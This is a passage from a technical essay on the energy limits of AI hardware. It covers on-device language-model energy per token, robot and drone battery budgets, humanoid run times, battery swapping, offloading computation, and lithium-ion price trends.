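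The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 250 million times the limit for erasing one bit. But multiplying two 16-bit numbers involves many bits. If we assume, for illustration, that each operation erases 1,000 bits, the chip still uses 250,000 times the minimum energy, so its efficiency could double about 18 more times. At 40% improvement a year, that would take 37 years. The energy density of an ordinary lithium-ion cell can double fewer than five times before it reaches the lithium–fluorine ceiling.

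Ordinary silicon will run into other limits long before that. According to Pinto and colleagues, charging a wire on a chip now takes at least 100,000 times the Landauer limit, so much of the remaining gap is out of reach for chips that send signals this way. Markov estimates that wires, and the circuits that boost signals along them, use 30% to 60% of a chip's energy. Pinto and colleagues cite more recent figures for graphics processors, which are lower but rise as the chips shrink, from about 14% of switching power with 28-nanometre technology to 22% with 7-nanometre.

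Lowering the supply voltage offers a more definite gain. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, and Markov puts the lowest workable supply at around 0.2 volts, a fifth of the usual level when he wrote. That would cut switching energy by a factor of 25, or 4.6 doublings, about as many as the battery has left. But chips run much more slowly at such voltages, and leakage takes a larger share of the energy.

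In principle, a computer that never erases information could avoid the Landauer limit. Markov describes superconducting circuits that have gone below it at 4 degrees above absolute zero, but they don't seem to scale to large sizes.

### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or about 480 Wh a day, which would fit in 2 kg of ordinary lithium-ion cells. So physics allows very capable computing to run on a battery that a person could easily carry. This doesn't show that silicon can do the same, or how soon.

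According to *Neuromorphic engineering*, most of the energy in a typical computer goes into moving data rather than calculating. Loading one byte from a separate memory chip takes about a thousand times as much energy as an addition. The brain instead stores memory in the connections between the neurons that do the computing. Neurons also send few signals, and each one can carry a lot of information. For example, the precise timing of a single pulse from a retinal cell may convey up to 7 bits.

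Neuromorphic chips copy some of these features. They place memory next to or inside the computing circuits, keep the model's parameters in place, and send signals only when something changes. Engineers have used these ideas to build fast, sensitive cameras and AI chips that need very little power, but they have not yet shown that such a chip can run a large language model on a fraction of the energy. Researchers still test many neuromorphic chips on toy problems such as recognizing handwritten digits, and few of these chips have become commercial products.

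Most of this work has also gone into tiny devices, where it saves little power. Cutting an AI chip's power use from milliwatts to microwatts hardly helps a device whose sensor, radio or status light uses more than that. *Neuromorphic engineering* therefore recommends larger chips that use tens of watts, like the brain. Such chips could be used in robots, but they would have to compete directly with graphics processors there.

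### A language model on one phone battery

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model reads the whole prompt at once, then writes its answer one token at a time. Writing the answer uses most of the energy.

Samsung's Galaxy A56, a mid-range phone from 2025, has a battery of 5,000 milliampere-hours. At about 3.8 volts that is 19 Wh, or 68,400 joules. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *MNN-AECS*, ran small language models on this phone and four other unplugged Android phones, and measured the energy that left the battery. With their software, the A56 used 0.43 joules per token to run Qwen 2.5 3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. One charge therefore buys

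68,400 / 0.43 ≈ 159,000 tokens,

or about 120,000 words at the usual three quarters of a word per token. The phone wrote 9.2 tokens per second, so it would take nearly five hours and draw about 4 watts. This assumes that the model gets the whole battery. Someone willing to spend a tenth of a charge on it would get about 30 answers of 500 tokens each.

A model of this size needs about 6 billion operations per token, so the phone performed 14 billion operations per joule, a hundredth of the H100's peak. The phone's figure is lower mainly because the chip has to fetch all of the model's parameters, about 1.5 gigabytes, from memory for each token, and it uses each parameter for only a couple of operations.

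*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortfall on a dedicated AI chip, the Hailo-10H, attached to a small Raspberry Pi computer. The maker rates the chip at 40 trillion operations per second on less than 5 watts, or more than 8 trillion operations per joule. Running a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the whole system used 0.27 joules per token, or about 11 billion operations per joule. A chip's rated efficiency is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens a battery charge can generate.

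A data centre can fetch the parameters once and use them for many people's questions. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, found that Nvidia's B200 used 11 to 20 times less energy per question when it handled 64 at once instead of one. A phone has only one user, so it can't share the energy used to fetch parameters among many people's questions.

A phone uses less energy per token when it reads a prompt than when it writes, because it processes many of the prompt's tokens together. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared the processors inside recent phones, including the neural processing unit (NPU), which phone makers promote as an efficient way to run AI. On a OnePlus 15 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the NPU used 0.006 joules per token to read the prompt, while the ordinary processor used 0.015. But when writing, the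 NPU used 0.32 joules per token with Qualcomm's own software, and the ordinary processor used only 0.10. NPUs have a smaller amount of fast memory on the chip than the ordinary processor and fetch data from main memory more slowly.

The NPU's energy use is partly a software problem. Cai and colleagues estimate that better settings could cut it by up to 53%. One other program has already brought it slightly below that of the ordinary processor, though with a less accurate version of the model.

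### Gains from chips, software and models

Huang and colleagues tested phones spanning about five years with the same model and software, which gives a rough measure of progress. The 2019 Honor V30 Pro used 0.25 joules per token for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the 2024 Xiaomi 15 Pro used 0.15. Efficiency improved by 11% a year, less than half the 24% for computers in general. Battery capacity grew from 4,100 to 6,100 milliampere-hours, or 8% a year. Tokens per charge rose by a factor of 2.5, and about 44% of the growth came from the battery.

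This comparison suggests that a battery share of 15% is too low for phones that run language models. Writing text depends on memory, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic, while phone makers have fit in more battery capacity through silicon anodes and other methods. But two phones from different makers can't establish a trend, and higher capacity can come from a bigger battery as well as a better one.

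Software made as much difference as five years of new hardware. On the Galaxy A56, the popular program llama.cpp used 0.92 joules per token for the 3-billion-parameter model, which gives 74,000 tokens per charge, compared with 159,000 for Huang and colleagues' program. Llama.cpp ran the model on all eight of the processor's cores. Huang and colleagues' program was faster and used only two, which was enough because extra cores mostly wait for data from memory.

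Running the hardware more slowly also saves energy. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EnerInfer*, found that a 20% reduction in speed on a phone gave 40% more tokens per joule. People read only about 5 tokens per second, so they may not notice the difference. The complete EnerInfer system improved efficiency on phones by up to 65%, counting only the NPU and memory, but the whole device's energy use fell by at most 11%.

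A phone can save this energy only once, by switching to the best two cores at the best speed, whereas chips and models can keep improving.

To separate the contributions of chips and models, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on about a million questions. They divided the share of questions that a model answered well by the average power it drew, and called the result intelligence per watt. They paired each year's best local model with a leading accelerator outside the data centre. The share of questions these pairs handled rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7.

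A battery stores energy, so for a phone or a robot the energy used per answer matters more than the power drawn. The gain per joule was 18-fold, the product of a 3.1-fold gain from models and a 5.9-fold gain from hardware. The hardware's share is larger because newer chips finish sooner as well as drawing less power. On a logarithmic scale, models account for about 40% of the gain and hardware for about 60%.

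These factors don't carry over directly to phones. The 2023 hardware was a workstation graphics card and the 2025 hardware was an Apple M4 Max, so the comparison mixes two classes of machine. The best model of 2025, GPT-OSS-120B, ran on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, while the phones in these studies have 4 to 16. The factor for models measures the quality of the answers, so a model that answers three times as many questions correctly makes a charge more useful without increasing the number of operations per charge.

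In the same study, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested a phone more directly. They ran a 4-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 16 Pro, storing each parameter first in 16 bits and then in 4. The energy per question fell from 1,110 joules to 350 because the phone had less data to fetch, while the share of correct answers fell from 42.5% to 38%. On the same chip, a 19 Wh battery would cover about 60 questions with the 16-bit version and nearly 200 with the 4-bit version.

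### Larger models and longer answers

Users and developers can use these gains for more demanding computing instead of longer battery life. The energy per token rises almost in proportion to the size of the model. The table shows how many tokens a 19 Wh battery could generate, based on Cai and colleagues' measurements of the OnePlus 15's ordinary processor. They counted only the energy used by the phone's main chip, with the screen off, so the token counts are higher than for the Galaxy A56.

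| Model | Joules per token | Tokens per second | Tokens from 19 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.066 | 62 | 1,040,000 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.092 | 48 | 740,000 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.18 | 25 | 380,000 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.39 | 12 | 175,000 |

The largest model needs six times as much computing as the smallest. At 29% growth a year, computing per charge takes about seven years to increase sixfold.

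Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses even more energy. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, the Galaxy A56 gets 29 answers from a charge instead of 318.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use tools such as a web browser, need even more energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a much larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, on the M4 Max and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. It used 15.7 kilojoules per task and got 14% right. A phone-sized battery would power four such tasks, which would produce less than one correct result on average.

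In Pinto and colleagues' data, computing efficiency grew by 40% a year from 1975 to 2022, but the amount of information processed grew by 75% a year, so electricity use rose by 24% a year. From 2018 to 2022, efficiency and processing grew at about the same rate, so electricity use barely rose. That estimate did not include AI, and Pinto and colleagues suspect that demand for AI may be growing faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's 2026 page reports that demand for AI computing has grown faster than hardware efficiency, which has improved by 40% a year.

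A data centre can meet rising demand by drawing more power, but a phone has to send the work elsewhere. Doing so saves only a modest amount of the phone's battery. In Zou and colleagues' test, a phone that used a local model to polish a text drew about 1.4 times as much power as one that sent the text to a data centre. The stronger reason to send a question away is that the phone can't run a model good enough to answer it.

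### When heat is the tighter limit

Besides the total energy in its battery, a phone is limited by heat, which restricts how fast it can use that energy. Phones have no fan, and according to Zou and colleagues the back of the case should stay below 42 °C for comfort. Some of the phones Huang and colleagues tested drew 8 to 10 watts when running a language model with standard software.

Tummalapalli and colleagues had an iPhone 16 Pro write the same 819-token essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between runs. The phone began at 40 tokens per second. By the third run, after less than a minute of writing, it had warmed up and slowed down. It ended at 24 tokens per second, a loss of 41.5%, and had used 5% of its battery. At that rate of battery use, a full charge would produce about 400 essays, or 330,000 tokens. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by only 15%, but the team had turned off its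 screen and chosen settings that kept it cool. The Hailo chip and its small computer together drew less than 2 watts, and the chip didn't slow down. But it took over a minute to write a 500-token reply, which is too slow for a conversation.

Battery charge and heat matter little for someone who asks a few questions an hour, because the phone cools down between answers, but they limit an assistant that listens, watches or works all day. A more efficient chip eases both limits because it uses less energy and produces less heat per token. A better battery only lets the phone run longer at the speed its temperature allows.

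Smart glasses are the most constrained case. If the frame has room for 4 grams of cells at 250 Wh/kg, the glasses carry 1 Wh, about a twentieth of the phone's energy. That is enough for about 19,000 tokens from the 1-billion-parameter model, which used 0.185 joules per token on the Galaxy A56. The A56 drew 4 watts running this model. At that power, the glasses' battery would last 15 minutes, and they would give off all of that heat next to the wearer's temple.

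To last a 12-hour day, the same glasses could draw an average of only 0.08 watts in total, including power for the camera, microphones and radio. Doubling the specific energy of the cells, which takes 18 years at 4% growth, would raise this to 0.17 watts. Running the language model on a phone or in a data centre avoids most of the problem, and the glasses' battery then mainly limits how long the camera and radio can stay on.

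## Robots and drones, where movement uses most of the energy

Unlike a phone, a robot or drone has to power motors as well as a computer. Its run time t on a usable energy of E is therefore

t = E / (P_move + P_comp)

If computing takes a fraction f of a machine's total power, a chip that used no energy would make the machine run 1/(1 − f) times as long. If the machine moves in the same way, no improvement in chips can extend its running time further.

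If a humanoid robot draws 1,200 watts, of which 100 go to computing, then computing's share of the power, f, is 8.3%. A chip that used no power would lengthen the run time by 9%. Batteries that improve by 4% a year would add as much in a little over two years. Halving the power used for movement would lengthen the run time by 85%.

### How robots divide their power

Computing uses a small share of a walking robot's power because legs need so much. *ToddlerBot* (2025) describes a small open-source humanoid whose computer and camera draw about 15 watts, while its motors draw an estimated 60 watts when it walks. Wheels need much less power. *Power-Efficient Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) attributes about half of a typical mobile robot's power use to its motors. *Modeling the power consumption of a Wifibot* (2015) reports that a small wheeled robot used over half of its power just to stay switched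 on and a quarter to move.

In some robots, computing uses more energy than everything else combined. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) studied robots including the Stretch 3, a wheeled machine with one arm and a 216 Wh battery. Its sensors and motors draw about 30 watts, so the battery can run them for about seven hours. Large onboard processors such as Nvidia's Jetson Thor drained robot batteries up to 160% faster. At that rate, the Stretch 3 would draw 78 watts in total and its battery would last less than three hours.

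| Robot | Electronics' share of power | Most that perfect electronics could add to run time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (illustrative) | 8% | 9% |
| ToddlerBot, walking | 20% | 25% |
| Typical mobile robot | up to 50% | up to 100% |
| Stretch 3 with a large processor | about 60% | about 160% |

Movement's share of the energy also depends on what the robot is doing. Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026), in *Stay Seated*, measured the battery power of the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. It drew 111 watts standing and 101 watts sitting on a chair, so its 421 Wh battery would last about four hours in either position. Sitting saved only 10 watts, and most of the remaining power probably goes to electronics. More efficient chips would therefore help a humanoid that mostly stands at a counter more than one that carries boxes.

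Measurements like these are still rare for humanoids. *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (2026) notes that most research on robot energy use concerns industrial arms. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025), a review of studies from 2020 to 2024, found that motors use the most energy, followed by computing, which still uses a meaningful share.

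The 1/(1 − f) limit doesn't hold if a better computer changes how the machine moves. In *MAVBench* (2019), a set of tests for small drones, the rotors used most of the power and the computer only a small part. A drone that maps its surroundings as it flies is limited in speed by how fast its computer processes images. With five times the processing speed, the drone finished its mission sooner and used only about a quarter of the energy. It couldn't stay in the air much longer, but it could fly almost four times as many missions per charge. A humanoid that stands and waits for its AI model to choose the next step could save energy in the same way.

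### Humanoid battery packs and their run times

*Leading the Pack* (Bergschneider, Ke and colleagues, 2026) collects the published specifications of 15 humanoid robots. Most run for one to five hours on a charge, and the largest credible pack holds 3.8 kWh. For seven of these robots, the table below gives the average power, calculated as pack energy divided by run time, and the energy needed to run for eight hours at that power.

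| Robot | Pack (kWh) | Run time (hours) | Average power (W) | Energy for 8 hours (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 | 0.86 | 2.5 | 350 | 2.8 |
| Figure 02 | 2.25 | 5 | 450 | 3.6 |
| Agibot A2 Ultra | 0.7 | 1.5 | 470 | 3.7 |
| PAL Robotics TALOS | 1.11 | 1.5 | 740 | 5.9 |
| Apptronik Apollo | 3.2 | 4 | 800 | 6.4 |
| Tesla Optimus | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1,530 | 12.3 |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | 3.8 | 1 | 3,800 | 30.4 |

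Several of the published figures can't be right. Bergschneider and colleagues list 3.2 kWh for Apollo in their table but 480 Wh in their text, and give four hours of work in both places. At 480 Wh, Apollo would average 120 watts, barely more than the smaller G1 uses to stand still, so 3.2 kWh is more plausible for real work. They list 4.32 kWh for the older Figure 01, but its listed range of 8.64 km is exactly what a robot covers in two hours at 4.32 km/h, so 4.32 is probably a speed entered in the wrong column. They also give the G1 ten hours, more than twice as long as it could stand on the battery that Yanagida and colleagues describe.

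Tesla's pack is easier to check. An earlier version of the Optimus robot used 126 standard cylindrical cells, which held about 2.2 kWh in total. That is 17.6 Wh per cell, which is normal for cells of that size. At 250 Wh/kg, the cells weigh about 9 kg in total.

### Does a full shift need 10 to 20 kWh?

Bergschneider and colleagues argue that a humanoid needs four times today's battery capacity, or 10 to 20 kWh, to work a full shift without a replacement. They start from human workers. People in physically demanding jobs use 140 to 420 watts of food energy. If they are active two thirds of the time and use 100 watts while resting, an eight-hour shift takes between

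8 × (⅔ × 140 + ⅓ × 100) ≈ 1,000 Wh

and, with 420 watts in place of 140, about 2,500 Wh. Bergschneider and colleagues put the likely requirement at 3 kWh or more, which takes heavier work or fewer breaks than they assume.

Some humanoids already carry that much energy, so the argument depends on robots being much less efficient than people. *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) seems to support this, since it found in simulations that human muscles were on average 3.3 times as efficient as robot actuators for the same motions. But it counted the energy a joint absorbs, such as when lowering a leg, differently for the two, adding it to the robot's total and subtracting it from the human's. The simulations also covered only mechanical power, not the losses in motors or the food energy that muscles turn into heat, so we can't use the factor of 3.3 to work out how large a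 battery has to be.

Robots and people can also be compared by cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance. By Bergschneider and colleagues' figures, a person uses 1.4 to 2.0 kWh to run a half-marathon (21.1 km), which is a cost of transport of 0.35 to 0.50 for a 70 kg runner. The specifications of the Figure 02 robot imply a range of 21.6 km on 2.25 kWh, which would be a cost of transport of about 0.55 if the robot also weighs 70 kg.

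Ranges calculated from makers' specifications are too optimistic. The specifications of Unitree's H1 imply a range of 30.6 km on 0.86 kWh, which would be less than half the energy per kilometre that a human runner needs. That range is too high, probably because Unitree measured the speed and the run time under different conditions. In November 2025, an Agibot A2 walked 106 km over three nights with frequent battery changes, and Bergschneider and colleagues estimate that it covered about 5 km per battery. Its specifications imply 10.5 km per battery.

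The 10 to 20 kWh estimate is simpler to justify from a robot's power draw than from a comparison with humans. A robot that drains a 3 kWh pack in two hours under load draws 1,500 watts, so it needs 12 kWh for eight hours. That figure fits Optimus, but Atlas would need far more. Five of the seven robots in the table would need only 3 to 6 kWh at their stated average power, though they would need more for hard work. So 10 kWh is a reasonable estimate for a strong robot that lifts and carries all day, but too high for one that mostly stands and handles light objects.

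### The Beijing half-marathons

Two races in Beijing tested humanoids outside their makers' laboratories. TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) reports that Tiangong Ultra, a 55 kg robot, won the first one in April 2025 in 2 hours 40 minutes, with three battery swaps. Each of its four batteries therefore lasted about 5.3 km and 40 minutes on average, compared with the 10 km and one hour in its specifications. The developers told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that they had cut each swap to three or four minutes, so the three swaps took only 6% to 8% of the race. The robot also fell once because a battery failed, according to Asia Times.

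A year later, a robot called Lightning finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. Its maker is the smartphone company Honor, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Tiangong Ultra cut its time to 1 hour 15 minutes, according to *Humanoid robot beats human half marathon record in China race* by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026). Only 47 of the 102 teams finished.

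The robots' performance depends on motor cooling and light legs as well as batteries, which did not become three times as good in a year. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, says in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that the bottleneck in long runs is cooling the motors, which Honor did with circulating liquid. He also points to the robots' light shins and feet. A runner loses energy each time a foot hits the ground, but loses less with lighter legs.

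One supplier told Xu and colleagues that the cooling systems had to remove more than 2,000 watts of heat. A robot that drew 2,000 watts for the whole 50 minutes would use 1.7 kWh, which 7 kg of ordinary cells can store, so Lightning could have run the race on one battery. Judges recorded every battery swap, but the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) doesn't give the number for the winner.

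Either way, 50 minutes is shorter than any run time in the specifications above. The race tested speed, cooling and durability on a course the teams had mapped and rehearsed. A robot that works a shift has to last about ten times as long.

### Why a bigger battery stops helping

The obvious way to get a longer run time is to carry more battery, but the robot then has to move the extra weight. Let e be the pack's specific energy, m_b its mass, m_0 the mass of everything else, and k the movement power per kilogram. If movement power rises in proportion to total weight, the run time is

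t = e m_b / (k (m_0 + m_b) + P_comp).

Suppose the 1,200-watt humanoid weighs 60 kg without its battery and carries a 10 kg battery that stores 210 Wh/kg. It uses 1,100 watts to move, or 15.7 watts per kilogram of its 70 kg total weight.

| Pack weight | Stored energy | Average power | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 2.1 kWh | 1,200 W | 1.8 hours |
| 20 kg | 4.2 kWh | 1,360 W | 3.1 hours |
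| 40 kg | 8.4 kWh | 1,670 W | 5.0 hours |
| 80 kg | 16.8 kWh | 2,300 W | 7.3 hours |

The first doubling of the battery adds 77% to the run time, but the third adds only 45%. However large the battery, the run time can't exceed e/k, or 13.4 hours. An eight-hour shift would require a 99 kg, 21 kWh pack, but only 9.6 kWh if the added capacity weighed nothing. Real robots would do worse, because a heavier body also needs stronger motors and a stronger frame.

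Better cells would avoid the problem, but a 20 kg pack would have to store about 540 Wh/kg for the robot to work for eight hours. Even Tianjin University's laboratory pack reached only 481 Wh/kg.

Space is also tight, since most humanoids carry the battery in the chest. Bergschneider and colleagues propose a benchmark of 10 kWh in about 10 litres. Today's packs take up 3 to 7 litres. They estimate that a finished battery system stores 33% to 60% as much energy per litre as its cells, because casing, cooling and electronics take up space. To meet the benchmark, the cells would have to store between 1,700 and 3,000 Wh/L. The best cells on sale store about 1,000 Wh/L, and the record 711 Wh/kg laboratory cell stored 1,654 Wh/L.

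### The best battery weight for a hovering drone

Extra weight costs a drone even more. To hover, its rotors have to push air downwards with a force equal to the drone's weight W. If the rotors sweep an area A and the air has density ρ, the air passes through them at a speed of √(W/2ρA). The minimum power is the force times this speed:

P = W^1.5 / √(2ρA)

A drone that weighs twice as much needs 2.8 times the power. Since the stored energy is proportional to m_b, the endurance is proportional to

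m_b / (m_0 + m_b)^1.5.

This expression peaks when m_b = 2m_0, so a drone hovers longest when its battery weighs twice as much as everything else, and any heavier battery shortens the flight.

| Battery weight relative to the rest | Hovering power relative to no battery | Endurance relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 71% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 92% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 100% |
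| 4 | 11.2 | 93% |

Designers have good reason to keep the battery well below the weight that maximizes endurance. Increasing its weight from one to two times that of the rest of the drone adds only 9% to the endurance but nearly doubles the power the motors must deliver. The formula also ignores the extra weight of more powerful motors. Doubling the specific energy of the cells, in contrast, doubles the endurance at any battery weight, so drone makers will pay for 450 Wh/kg cells that wear out after 150 cycles.

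The weight of a drone's computer can matter as much as its power use. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) therefore treats speed, power and mass as separate ways that computing affects a mission. If a 1 kg drone hovers on 150 watts, adding a computer and heat sink weighing 100 grams together raises the hovering power by 15%, or 23 watts, which could easily be more than the computer itself uses. A more efficient chip also reduces the power the rotors need, because its heat sink can be smaller.

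### Swapping and fast charging

A robot needs a battery that lasts the whole shift only if it can't stop to recharge or swap batteries. For most jobs, the more useful measure is the share of time the robot spends working, which equals the working time per charge divided by the sum of that time and the length of the stop.

| Method | Work per charge | Stop | Share of time at work |
|---|---|---|---|
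| Ordinary charging, two-hour pack | 120 min | 1–5 hours | 29–67% |
| Tiangong Ultra, swaps during the 2025 race | about 37 min | 3–4 min | about 91% |
| Agility Digit 5, fast charging | 90 min | 9 min | 91% |
| Apptronik Apollo, swapping | up to 240 min | under 30 s | over 99% |

Battery swapping already works in factories. Bergschneider and colleagues report that Figure 02 robots worked on BMW production lines over 11 months, with their batteries exchanged during ten-hour shifts. Walker S2, a robot from the Chinese company UBTech, changes its own batteries at a dock. It carries two, so one can keep it running while it replaces the other.

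Spare packs for battery swapping are cheap. If a pack lasts two hours and takes five to recharge, each robot needs four to run continuously. Four 2 kWh packs cost about $940 at the average price of $117 per kWh. Swapping also makes cycle life more important than weight, because a lighter pack saves only a few stops. Standardization is a greater difficulty than cost, as makers have not agreed on a pack size, voltage or connector. A removable pack also can't serve as part of the robot's frame, and it is harder to cool with liquid.

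Fast charging needs no spare packs. Agility Robotics, an American company whose Digit robots work in warehouses, announced Digit 5 in October 2026 and promises that it will work for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge. In an eight-hour shift, the robot would work for about 7 hours 15 minutes. But the charger has to deliver ten times the robot's average power, or 5 kilowatts for a robot that averages 500 watts.

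Such rapid charging is also hard on the cells. If each charge fills the whole pack, the cells charge at nearly 7C, and a robot working around the clock would charge more than 14 times a day and go through 1,400 full cycles in about three months. Agility therefore probably charges only part of the pack each time, or uses cells that store less energy but last much longer. A queuing study cited by Bergschneider and colleagues found that slow charging can outperform fast charging after enough cycles, because the batteries degrade less.

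Operators can also buy a second robot and let one work while the other charges. This needs no new technology, but a second robot costs more than a few spare packs. A cable removes the energy limit and can also carry data. It suits a robot that stays at one workstation, but it restricts the robot's reach and can get tangled.

Bergschneider and colleagues suggest non-rechargeable batteries for a rescue robot that may have to work only once. Such batteries, like the Dalian cell, can store more energy than rechargeable ones.

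### Solid-state packs in humanoids

The Chinese car maker XPeng has started producing batteries for its humanoid robot IRON, according to Playtech's *Robotul umanoid care seamănă izbitor cu un om primește o baterie revoluționară*. XPeng plans to begin mass-producing the robot by the end of 2026 and to deliver the first ones in 2027, mainly for greeting customers and giving information in shops. It first promoted IRON as having all-solid-state batteries, but earlier Chinese reports suggested that the cells might use both solid and liquid electrolytes. The company hasn't published enough about the cells to show which type they are.

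The Korean business magazine Hankyung describes a draft Chinese standard that counts a cell as all-solid only if it loses no more than 0.5% of its weight when dried in a vacuum, because any liquid would evaporate.

Expensive batteries are easier to afford in humanoids than in cars because humanoids use much smaller packs. Hankyung estimates that solid-state batteries cost five to six times as much per kilowatt-hour as lithium-ion batteries. At that ratio, a humanoid's 2 kWh pack would cost about $1,200 to $1,400 instead of $230, while a car's 50 kWh pack would cost at least $23,000 more than it does now.

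XPeng says its batteries passed impact and puncture tests, which matters for a heavy machine that can fall over near people. But a solid electrolyte doesn't by itself lengthen run time.

### Using less energy to move

The illustrative humanoid would gain far more from efficient legs than from efficient chips. Robots spend most of their energy on movement, especially lifting and rapid acceleration, according to the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cited in Xinhua's *New battery innovation boosts humanoid robot performance in China* (2025). Many humanoids use quasi-direct-drive motors, which have little gearing between the motor and the joint. These respond quickly and gently to contact, but Yanagida and colleagues explain that they draw current and heat up even when they only hold a position. Sudden movements also need a lot of power, so the battery has to supply it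 in short bursts, which rules out some of the cells with the highest specific energy.

Software can also make movement more efficient. Yanagida and colleagues trained a simulated G1 to push itself around on an office chair, and penalized it when its feet slipped. The penalty reduced the energy the robot used per metre, but the robot followed commands less accurately. Some of the controllers learned to sit still when told to move diagonally forwards. This didn't happen when the team also trained the robot to move symmetrically, or started its training at slower speeds.

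### Sending the computing to a data centre

A robot can save computing energy by sending its camera images to a remote processor and receiving instructions. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) compares a large model of this kind, run on a remote workstation processor, with a small predictor on the robot that fills in the movements between calls to the large model. The large model took 289 milliseconds and used 40 joules per decision, while the predictor took 21 milliseconds and used 0.12 joules.

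If they run continuously, the larger of these models draws about 140 watts and the smaller about 6, not counting what the processors use when idle. On a Stretch 3, the large model would cut the run time from seven hours to just over one, and the small model would cut it to six.

A robot that offloads its computing to a server still uses energy on the task. *Intra-DP* (2025) reports that a robot's computer drew 95% of its active power while it waited for the server. Offloading everything still used the least energy, but designers save the most energy if they can leave the powerful computer off the robot. The robot also uses energy to prepare and transmit its video. *Energy-aware Joint Orchestration of 5G and Robots* (2025) found that the software that handled a camera's video stream used more power than the camera drew through its cable.

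Delay is a more serious problem. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second travels 5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, enough to miss a cup. Pohland and colleagues found that a few tens of milliseconds of extra delay reduced how accurately robots handled objects by more than 10%. Compressing the video to save bandwidth reduced accuracy by nearly 20%.

Doing all the computing on board also has drawbacks. In the same study, a processor with 32 gigabytes of memory couldn't hold all the models a robot needed, and the slower speed of small processors halved accuracy in handling objects. More powerful onboard hardware can be fast enough. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts the delay of a model with nearly 3 billion parameters at 53 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor, or 19 decisions per second. But this type of processor drained the batteries so quickly in Pohland and colleagues' tests.

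The best division of work between onboard and remote computers therefore depends on the robot. A wheeled robot with a small battery can run for hours longer if it does its heavy computing remotely. The 1,200-watt humanoid would run at most 9% longer, so the main reason to connect it to a data centre is to use a model too large for its onboard computer. It would still have to control its balance on board, because it could fall if the connection dropped.

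## The falling price of batteries and storage for AI data centres

For a data centre, a battery's price matters more than its weight, and the price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen much faster than their specific energy has risen.

### Cell and pack prices since 1991

Ziegler and Trancik combined 25 series of cell prices and adjusted them for inflation. The price per kilowatt-hour fell by about 97% from 1991 to 2018. From 1992 to 2016 it fell by an average of 13.1% a year, which halves the price every 4.9 years. Earlier estimates ranged from 8.8% to 29% a year, partly because researchers chose different periods and mixed different cell shapes.

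Our World in Data's *The price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen by 99% since 1991* extends the series to 2024 and shows the trend continuing. IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades* puts the price at about $9,200 per kWh in 1991 and $78 in 2024, a fall of 13.5% a year. The cells in a standard electric car cost about $5,000 today and would have cost nearly $600,000 in 1991.

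The table compares these rates with others for lithium-ion cells and chips.

| Quantity | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Specific energy of near-best cells, 1991 to 2018 | +4.3% | 16 years |
| Price per kWh, 1992 to 2016 | −13.1% | 4.9 years |
| Price per kWh, adjusted for energy density, 1992 to 2016 | −17.1% | 3.7 years |
| Calculations per second per dollar, long-term trend | +30.9% | 2.6 years |
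| Transistors per chip under Moore's law | +41% | 2 years |

Measured by price, batteries have improved about half as fast as computing. Koh and Magee's estimate, that energy per dollar rose 3.1% a year, is much lower because it mostly covers lead-acid batteries.

In the third row, a smaller battery counts as a better product. Ziegler and Trancik divided the price per kWh by the energy stored per litre. Each year the price falls to 0.869 of its previous value and energy density rises by 4.7%, so the result falls to 0.869 / 1.047 = 0.83 of its previous value, a decline of 17%. They gave price and density equal weight because they had no survey of what buyers wanted. Equal weight may suit phones, but a data centre has more room for batteries, so the 13% decline in price alone is the better figure there.

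Pack prices have followed a similar path, falling from an average of $1,474 per kWh in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or 16% a year, according to McKerracher, who heads clean transport research at BloombergNEF. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest annual fall to excess factory capacity, competition, and a shift to lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a cathode material without nickel or cobalt.

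In 2026 the average pack price rose to $117 per kilowatt-hour. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111 instead of $108, probably because the new survey restates earlier prices in current dollars. The increase is therefore 5%, rather than the 8% calculated from $108. Prices had risen only once before since 2010, in 2022, and remain 92% below their 2010 level after inflation.

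### Wright's law

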